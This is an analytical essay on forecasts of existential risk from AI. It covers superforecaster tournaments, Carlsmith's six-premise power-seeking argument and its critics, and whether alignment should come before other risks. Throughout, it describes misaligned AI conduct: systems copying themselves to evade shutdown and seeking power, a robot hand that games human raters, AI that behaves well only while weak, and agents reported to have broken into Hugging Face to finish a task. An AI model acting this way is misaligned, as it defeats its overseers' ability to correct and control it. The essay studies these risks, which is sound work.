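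For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well. The median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

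Ignorance of the other side's case was therefore probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", which are events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates if they did. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would put the risk by 2100 at if it happened. Before considering any crux, the two sides' median estimates of that risk were 25% and 0.1%. These are the median answers for six of the cruxes.

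| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
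| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

Progress on alignment would reassure the concerned group more than anything else. A theoretical solution would cut its median estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Many sceptics already expected people to solve the problem, or thought that killing everyone would be too hard even for a misaligned system. Before becoming more worried, they wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, or technology capable of wiping out humanity. For each group, the most informative of the 2030 questions was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

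The METR question narrowed the disagreement between the two sides most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Weighting these outcomes by how likely the pair thought they were gives an expected gap of about 21.5 points. The best available question would therefore remove about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because Yael would be less concerned if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

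Part of the reason is that a person's present estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will be 1% in a few years. Sceptics can therefore expect to change their estimates only slightly, yet change them a lot if something happens that they thought unlikely. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of real-world evidence the sceptics asked for, but it is still some way from the crux as the study worded it, which requires self-replication, acquiring resources and evading shutdown.

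The two sides were much closer about the distant future. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and also included other disasters, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives very bad, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Many sceptics thought AI would eventually be very dangerous, but not before 2100. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things must go wrong before everyone dies, while the concerned group thought humanity's survival alongside something more intelligent would depend on many things going right. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which group has the better starting assumption.

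### How far to trust the numbers

Superforecasters earned their reputation for accuracy by answering short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large forecasting competition the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody has shown that people who are good at those questions are also good at predicting events 75 years away. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because none of them would survive it.

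Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict other forecasters' answers, offer an earlier but doubtful test of accuracy. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. That could explain their scores without making them any better at predicting the future.

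The choice of experts could push estimates the other way. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out but only 19% of superforecasters did, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who have good reasons to fear AI are also more likely to study it and to join a movement that worries about it, so none of this proves the experts wrong. But the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

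Wording can matter far more than either of these effects. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would change an estimate several thousandfold. Wording also affected AI researchers' answers in the AI Impacts survey. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly the same.

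The conditional forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement* also look unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering how the risk would change if AI killed people in two separate events, their median forecast was 37%. After about an hour on a slightly different version of the question, it was 17%, below their initial 25%. They had changed their minds about whether such disasters would be bad news or a useful warning.

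These problems affect the size of the estimates more than their order. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and pathogens, so some of the disagreement reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general. A tendency to overestimate all the risks would not change the ranking much, but an error specific to AI would change it, and events since 2022 have revealed such an error.

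The tournament asked when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030. It happened in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI in particular, and their 0.38% estimate, which the Lancet Commission relied on, should probably be higher.

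Superforecasters who answered the tournament's follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They raised this to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. On the same assumption, AI experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%. Underestimating the speed of AI progress could therefore account for a fourfold error in the superforecasters' figure. Correcting that error would still leave them below the experts, mostly because the two groups disagree about what advanced AI would do once it existed.

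## Why misaligned AI is thought likely to cause catastrophe, and the objections

Forecasters who agree that advanced AI is coming still disagree about what it would do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) split the case for catastrophe into six premises so that critics could say which they reject. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

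He focuses on systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have. Suppose a misaligned AI runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. The other town suffers, but engineers can find the fault and fix it. Now suppose the system also copies itself to other computers so that the engineers can't switch it off. To fix the fault, they now have to overcome the system's efforts to stop them. If systems like this are more capable than the people trying to stop them, humanity could lose control permanently.

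### The six premises and their total

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the chance that all of them hold by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith gives their answers, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

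| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build advanced AI that plans and understands power, at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
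| High-impact failures: some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total, which he rounds to 5%, changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. Raising his figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% gives 10.3%, and lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. Replacing only his figure for disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5% gives 0.6%. Raising feasibility to 100% gives only 7.9%. Changing a single premise can raise the total to at most 12.8%, which requires certainty about one of the two premises he rates least likely, at 40% each.

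In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises. Either alignment difficulty or disempowerment would have to rise to about 78% to produce the change alone, but smaller rises in several premises would also be enough. For example, 80%, 90%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% multiply to 12%. In November 2025, before joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical person there was.

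The numbers vary widely. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Reviewers of his report differed much more. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the total above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, and put the total at 0.00002%.

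### When such systems become feasible

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Their model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system got more computing power, or if people tried to turn it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, makes plans but doesn't qualify, because it models nothing beyond the board.

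His 65% drew on forecasts available in April 2021. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra implied a more than 65% chance that AI would transform the world by 2070. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038. AI researchers surveyed in 2017 put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 at more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance had moved up to 2047.

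Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought 65% was far too high. The philosopher David Wallace gave 10% and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 25%. Figures that low are hard to defend given what AI has done since. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad ten years before superforecasters expected it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 showed hacking and planning, both of which are part of Carlsmith's definition.

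Expectations about the pace of AI still varied widely in 2026. Hinton warned that AI might kill everyone within a decade, which assumes that dangerously capable systems could exist by the mid-2030s. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. But they are mostly predicting how fast people will adopt AI, and a laboratory could build a dangerous system long before most businesses had changed how they work.

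An early arrival could also affect the other premises, because people would have less time to learn how to align such systems and set up ways to catch failures. That matters more than the small direct increase in the 65%.

### Whether anyone needs systems that plan

Many useful tasks, such as classifying proteins or translating text, don't seem to require an AI that makes its own plans. Carlsmith adds that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, which people might have expected driving to require. So companies might be able to automate most work with specialised tools and avoid the danger.

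Carlsmith considers how a chief executive's job might be split among several AI systems. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, and others check the plans for legality and divide them into tasks. No single system is trying to run the company, but together they still make plans in pursuit of an objective. People could do some of the steps as a safeguard, but they would be slower than the machines, and competitors could gain by leaving people out.

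He also expects some systems to plan even when nobody asked for planning. Training a system to plan might be the most efficient way to make it learn new tasks quickly, or planning might emerge as developers train a system for something else. Carlsmith gives more weight to the simpler point that people want things done, which usually takes planning in a complicated world. OpenAI and its competitors now build agents for this purpose, which supports a figure above his 80%. The superforecasters gave 90%.

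### Whether alignment is harder than misalignment

This premise compares two kinds of system that companies might sell. A system can be safe in practice if it behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, even if it wouldn't be safe in every possible situation. Carlsmith thinks perfect alignment would be very difficult, but he is much less sure that safety in practice would be. His figure is only 40% because developers could limit what a system can do or where people use it, and could test it for unwanted power-seeking before releasing it.

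He sees two obstacles. One is that developers can usually reward only an approximation of what they want. In one experiment, people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to move so that it only appeared to them to be grasping it. The other is goal misgeneralisation, as in the coin game, which can happen even if the reward is perfect. In a simulation by Ackley and Littman, creatures evolved an attraction to trees, where they could hide from predators. The attraction became so strong that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave the trees.

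Yudkowsky and Soares believe that these obstacles make disaster almost certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals from the numbers.
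2. The goals that result are only loosely related to the ones developers were aiming for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and sweeteners without calories.
3. A superintelligence would have far more ways than humans to satisfy its odd preferences, and the best way is unlikely to include keeping people alive. People use resources it could use, and they might try to shut it down or build a rival.
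4. Developers can't learn by trial and error. They can test a system only while it is too weak to take over, and if it behaves differently once it is strong enough, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building it.

A serious objection to the evolution comparison is that today's language models have a representation of the goal before developers start training them to act on it. They learn from human writing, which includes countless descriptions of honesty, kindness and doing what someone asked. Humans could not easily have evolved a desire to pass on their genes because, as Carlsmith notes, they had no concept of genes until very recently. Training a language model might only have to strengthen a representation it already has, and the resulting values might be fairly close to human ones. Aschenbrenner suspected that even systems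 humans could not correct would have values that were only slightly off, and perhaps better than people's own.

The usual answer, which Carlsmith credits to Ord, is that understanding a goal is different from having it. In Carlsmith's example, AI agents rewarded with bananas might fully understand what their trainers mean by good behaviour, and behave well to get bananas, while caring only about bananas. Human writing also contains a lot of fraud, conquest and revenge, so a system that absorbed human values might not absorb the right ones.

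Still, the objection weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument much more than Carlsmith's. Their argument requires nearly every attempt at alignment with present methods to fail, while his requires only a substantial chance that aligned AI is harder to build than misaligned AI, and learning from human writing doesn't remove that chance.

When he moved to Anthropic, Carlsmith began working on what instructions its model, Claude, should have. He sees some merit in the argument that good instructions would do little to reduce the main danger, because writing a rule against taking over the world is much easier than building a system that reliably obeys it. But he thinks even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly chosen.

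Superforecasters thought each premise so far (feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty) more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their figures gives 42%, twice his 21%. Their overall estimate is lower because they gave the other three premises a combined chance of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

### Whether misaligned systems would seek power

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system that plans well enough has a reason to acquire them, even if power isn't one of its goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In an experiment at OpenAI, two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, but both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away a ramp they had no use for,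 because the seekers could use it to reach them.

A common objection is that humans also make plans, yet most don't try to dominate the world. Carlsmith replies that this depends a lot on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because success is unlikely and the effort is enormous, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system far more capable than everyone around it might find many kinds of power almost as easy to get as the cheque. A misaligned system might also lack the moral objections people have to some ways of gaining power.

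Thorstad makes a more careful objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that misaligned systems would seek enough power to threaten humanity, which the case for catastrophe requires. This is a much stronger claim than that power is useful for many goals, which is easy to show. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is that in a certain kind of simplified environment, keeping many options open is optimal for most possible goals. But keeping options open is far less drastic than overthrowing governments, and training does not pick goals at random from all the possible ones.

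*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that Thorstad's criticisms, like similar ones by the philosopher Gallow, mainly show that the claim has too little support and don't offer a comprehensive case that it is false. They are therefore a good reason to reject near-certainty of catastrophe, but a poor reason to put its probability near zero.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers whether an AI would usually benefit from seeking power. Specialising often brings more benefit than accumulating general resources, for an AI as for a business, so a system with a narrow task might do better to concentrate on that task. The paper finds some merit in this argument but suggests that huge amounts of power would probably still bring a worthwhile advantage over moderate amounts. How much an AI benefits from power may depend largely on its goal. A system that has to finish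 a report by Friday gains little from controlling a country, whereas one that has to maximise profits indefinitely could always use more resources.

Carlsmith's premise also requires the damage to exceed $1 trillion, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He gives a 35% chance of avoiding damage on that scale, largely because he expects smaller failures to come first and people to respond to them. He still puts the chance of such damage at 65% because he doubts the response will be enough when many companies and governments can use such systems and a few careless ones could cause a disaster.

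### Whether people could contain the failures

A trillion dollars of damage would not by itself disempower humanity. The sharpest numerical disagreement in the table is about whether disempowerment would follow. Superforecasters put the chance at 5%, and Carlsmith puts it at 40%.

The most influential argument for containment is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed the world without becoming anything like "a separate species". The thesis is a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. The essay distinguishes inventing an AI method from building products with it and from getting people to adopt those products. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators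 move slowly. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI governance, summarises its political conclusion as the view that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

Intelligence alone doesn't give a system power, which matters to Carlsmith's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI would have to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. A system that misread its instructions as badly as Bostrom's paperclip maker would fail long before it could run a factory, let alone control the Earth.

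History gives some support to this optimism. Carlsmith himself notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have mostly refrained from cloning humans. A frightening AI failure could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban.

But slow adoption restrains only systems that someone has to adopt, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need the company to adopt them. A system that behaves well in minor roles might also do so because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, the possibility that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Competition adds to the danger. If a safe system costs more or performs less well than a risky one, careful companies fall behind, and people who use safe AI to defend themselves may face attackers with better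 AI. Carlsmith also thinks capabilities might advance so quickly, with AI doing much of the research, that institutions would have no time to learn from the early failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended their position as a worldview. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that people with opposing worldviews can each find their own obvious. They thought it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them supporters, since one product update should not change anybody's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not refute their position. They planned to finish a book on the thesis in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

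Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is still at the centre of the debate. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they never called AI boring or unimportant. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't identify an error in the essay.

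The essay goes wrong, or at least needs an extra argument, if it treats gradual adoption as proof that humans will stay in control. Companies could spend thirty years handing important decisions to AI and still find that they couldn't take them back. The essay gives good reasons to put the probability of disempowerment below 40%, especially by 2070, but fewer reasons to put it as low as 5% once misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

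### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith thinks there is a 95% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently took control against humanity's will, while superforecasters put the chance at 40%. He is reluctant to defer to them because the question is largely about ethics, and skill at forecasting elections does little to help answer it.

People who give a low figure may believe the new rulers would create a good future. Very intelligent systems might discover what is morally right and act on it, or they might be conscious and happy. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would lead to good values. A program that aims to lose at chess gets better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, but it doesn't start trying to win or to relieve poverty. He accepts that AI systems may one day deserve rights and even a share of power, but he wants people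 to choose that deliberately instead of having it forced on them.

This premise affects the total less than its philosophical difficulty suggests. Replacing Carlsmith's 95% with the superforecasters' 40% lowers his total from 5.1% to 2.2%.

### Whether multiplying many steps makes the answer too low

Dividing an argument into enough steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely if people are reluctant to give any step a probability above 90%. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, and twelve to 28%, even if the conclusion is certain. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. If companies have already released misaligned systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably handling the problem badly, which should raise the estimated chance that they lose control.

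The answers show some signs of this bias. The superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, but their median answers for the separate premises multiply to only 0.2%. Part of that gap could arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Individual answers avoid that problem. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall chance of 65%, while his six figures multiply to 44%. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, showed no such gap, since his figures multiply to the same 30% that he gave overall.

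In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that the six premises direct attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares also thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. On that view, multiplying probabilities, which made catastrophe look unlikely, lowers the chance of survival instead. For example, if survival requires six successes, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, humanity has a 53% chance of surviving and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

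Carlsmith tried to check for these effects. He reduced the argument to three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded all six original premises so that they described things going well. Neither check is very strong. He admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six, and the rewording simply turned a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of avoiding it, leaving the structure that Soares criticises unchanged. Carlsmith also replies that a direct guess at the total has its own biases, since people making one can overlook how many things have to happen.

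Catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that Carlsmith treats the chance that all six premises hold as roughly the whole risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI. In the finished report, Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for the other routes. If the bias is as large as in Kokotajlo's answers, correcting it would raise Carlsmith's 5% estimate to about 7.5%. The bias can't explain most of the difference between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, because they disagree about the premises themselves.

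### Whether the whole argument is too speculative

Critics also object that every premise concerns systems nobody has observed, so multiplying the probabilities makes guesses look more precise than they are. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found that the evidence varied greatly between parts of the argument.

There was strong evidence that AI systems can meet a goal as specified while missing its purpose. Researchers had collected more than 70 examples, including some from real use. One system used in American healthcare predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on the care of Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. This did real harm, but nobody had found a case that came near catastrophe. The evidence that systems learn the wrong goal in training came only from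 demonstrations, in which researchers could observe a system's behaviour but not its goal. Hadshar found no convincing case of an AI seeking power in the real world, and the argument for expecting it was mostly theoretical.

Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and one of them conceded much of the objection. Clever sceptics had told this researcher that if they accepted arguments of this type, they would also have to believe many other people with crazy-sounding claims. The researcher agreed that such arguments are weaker evidence than people normally want before adopting expensive policies.

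Defenders reply that the systems of 2023 were too weak, or pursued goals too inconsistently, to seek power in any serious way. That is a reasonable explanation, but it commits them to accepting an absence of power-seeking in much stronger systems as evidence against the argument. The attack on Hugging Face makes Hadshar's finding an incomplete description of the evidence, although breaking into a company to finish a task is still very different from seeking lasting control.

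Confident sceptics also lack strong evidence. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics have made their case mostly in the media, and hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. A lack of evidence can't justify Thorstad's figure of 0.00002%, because someone who knows very little about future AI shouldn't be that sure it is safe. Hadshar concluded that nobody could be very confident that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

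Carlsmith has two similar doubts about his own report. He suspects that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. And most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He says he has tried to allow for both in his probabilities, so anyone lowering his 5% further on these grounds needs a reason to think he allowed too little.

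## The argument that advanced AI subsumes other existential risks

Carlsmith's estimates would make misaligned AI one of the largest dangers humanity faces, but a large danger doesn't have to come before all the others. To show that alignment does, its defenders rely on the subsumption argument:

1. Advanced AI will probably arrive before any other existential catastrophe happens.
2. If it is misaligned, it will cause an existential catastrophe, however well people have dealt with pandemics, nuclear weapons and everything else.
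3. If it is aligned, it will sharply lower all the remaining existential risks.
4. Humanity's total existential risk therefore depends mostly on whether advanced AI is aligned, so people should solve alignment first.

Suppose people spend thirty years making pandemics impossible, and then advanced AI arrives. If the AI is misaligned and kills everyone, the work only made those thirty years safer. If it is aligned, it could have built the same defences faster. Either way, the work changes humanity's long-term prospects only if a pandemic would otherwise have destroyed those prospects within the thirty years.

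### The order in which technologies arrive

The argument began as a question about timing. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom compared superintelligence with molecular nanotechnology, a technology for building things molecule by molecule that he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help humanity manage the risks of nanotechnology. Bostrom thought someone would probably build superintelligence eventually, so he concluded that building it "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise overall risk.

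In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky similarly compared AI with nanotechnology. He thought aligned AI would help people a great deal in dealing with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make AI any easier to align. The huge computers it made possible could also make misaligned AI easier to build. Other things being equal, he therefore preferred to face AI before nanotechnology, and before any other catastrophic technology that makes dealing with AI neither easier nor harder.

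The same test can also put something else ahead of AI. Yudkowsky thought people with enhanced intelligence would find alignment easier, and he would have been glad if they had come first. He worked on AI because he didn't expect them to come in time.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence would virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, either with countermeasures or by settling people in space. He also argues that it would reduce accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes and take better precautions. But Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so removing it would add only about a hundredth of a percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving the century. Bostrom (2009) agrees that the most severe risks of this century come from technologies people are expected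 to develop. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from stopping people from building or using terrible weapons, which is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with a distinction between two kinds of risk that clarifies the question of when to build advanced AI. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing through a change, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. Aligned AI would end the state risks, so each year without it prolongs exposure to them. Misaligned AI is the standard example of a transition risk, and postponing advanced AI reduces that risk only if people become better prepared in the meantime.

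### What ten years' delay would cost

Ord's estimates of existential risk, excluding AI and the dangers he could not identify, add up to roughly 3.6% per century, mostly from engineered pandemics. That is about 0.36 percentage points per decade if the risk is spread evenly.

Suppose advanced AI could arrive now with a 10% risk of catastrophic misalignment, and that an aligned system would remove every other existential risk. Waiting ten years would lower the total only if it cut the misalignment risk by more than about 0.36 points, which is 3.6% of its value. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because humanity can be destroyed only once. If d is the risk from other causes during the delay, m is the misalignment risk without the delay and m′ is the misalignment risk after it, waiting lowers total risk when

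d + (1 − d)m′ < m.

If m is 10% and d is 0.36%, m′ has to be below 9.67%. An extra decade of preparation therefore has to prevent about one in thirty of the cases in which AI would have destroyed humanity.

Other inputs raise the threshold. Ord also puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 and from other human activity at 1 in 50, which brings the non-AI total to about 9% and the required cut to about 0.8 points. His figures also cover a century in which advanced AI may arrive. If he assumed that AI would arrive halfway through and end the other dangers, the whole 3.6% would fall in the first fifty years, and a ten-year delay would add 0.72 points of risk.

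Delay is much harder to justify using the superforecasters' medians. They imply a roughly 0.62% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI, or 0.08 percentage points per decade. To offset that, a ten-year delay would have to cut their 0.38% risk from AI by about a fifth. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and the rest of the world is dangerous may even want to hurry. If misalignment risk is 1% and other risks total 20% per century, waiting ten years adds two points of risk, more than even perfect alignment could remove.

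All these figures are based on the assumption that aligned AI would remove every other existential risk. If it removed only half of that risk, delay would add about half as much risk, because people would face the other half anyway. If it removed none, delay would add no existential risk, though people would wait longer for AI's other benefits. Doubts about whether aligned AI would make the world safer therefore weaken the case for putting alignment first and strengthen the case for a pause.

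### How fast waiting would reduce the risk

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He puts state risks, which include nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, at only 0.003 percentage points per year in total. On these figures, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk, and even a thousand-year delay would add only about three percentage points of state risk.

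McAleese counts engineered pandemics and other dangerous future technologies as transition risks, so they are not part of the 0.003. Using Ord's figures, he puts the risk from them at about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, it could help people handle those technologies, but building it sooner would leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down all the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, though he admits that getting enough cooperation may be hard.

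His conclusion holds even if all the non-AI risks accumulate year by year. At Ord's 9% per century, they add about 0.09 percentage points a year. With the misalignment risk at 50%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by at least 0.045 points, less than a twentieth of the yearly reduction McAleese assumes. If the risk falls in a straight line, as he assumes, people should wait about fifty years, until it has almost gone. If each year of research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk, progress starts at the same speed but then slows. The best time to build superintelligence is then about 120 years away, when the misalignment risk has fallen to about 4%.

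The assumption that waiting makes AI safer is more doubtful. McAleese worries that hardware would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more groups could afford to build superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team. Competition would probably be worse and coordination harder. A war between major powers could also ruin the cooperation a careful transition needs.

He also expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can experiment on systems more like it. A year's pause just before superintelligence might therefore do more good than a decade's pause long before it, though it might do none if people used the year badly.

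### Whether another catastrophe comes first

If advanced AI is fifty years away, Ord's figures imply about a 2% chance that an existential catastrophe from another cause happens before then, or about 4.5% including the dangers he could not identify. If it is ten years away, the chance is below 1%. If Ord is even roughly right, the first premise is very likely true.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises a possible reason to think the background risk is higher than Ord estimates. Bostrom judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. But humanity sees no sign of other civilisations in space, perhaps because some unknown obstacle, called the Great Filter, almost always prevents spacefaring civilisations from arising. If that obstacle usually stops civilisations at about humanity's present stage, the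 background risk could be far higher than Ord thinks. Misaligned AI would be a poor candidate for the obstacle, because it might outlive its makers and spread through space itself. However, the Great Filter could equally lie in humanity's past. Life might hardly ever begin, in which case the absence of visible civilisations is no reason to expect disaster.

The argument's history also gives a reason for caution. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more, and urged people to rush to build friendly AI as protection. No such catastrophe happened, so anyone who had followed his advice would have rushed a very dangerous technology for protection they didn't need. His mistake doesn't make it more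 likely that something else will come before AI now, but it is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about the order in which technologies will arrive, especially when they are used to argue for haste.

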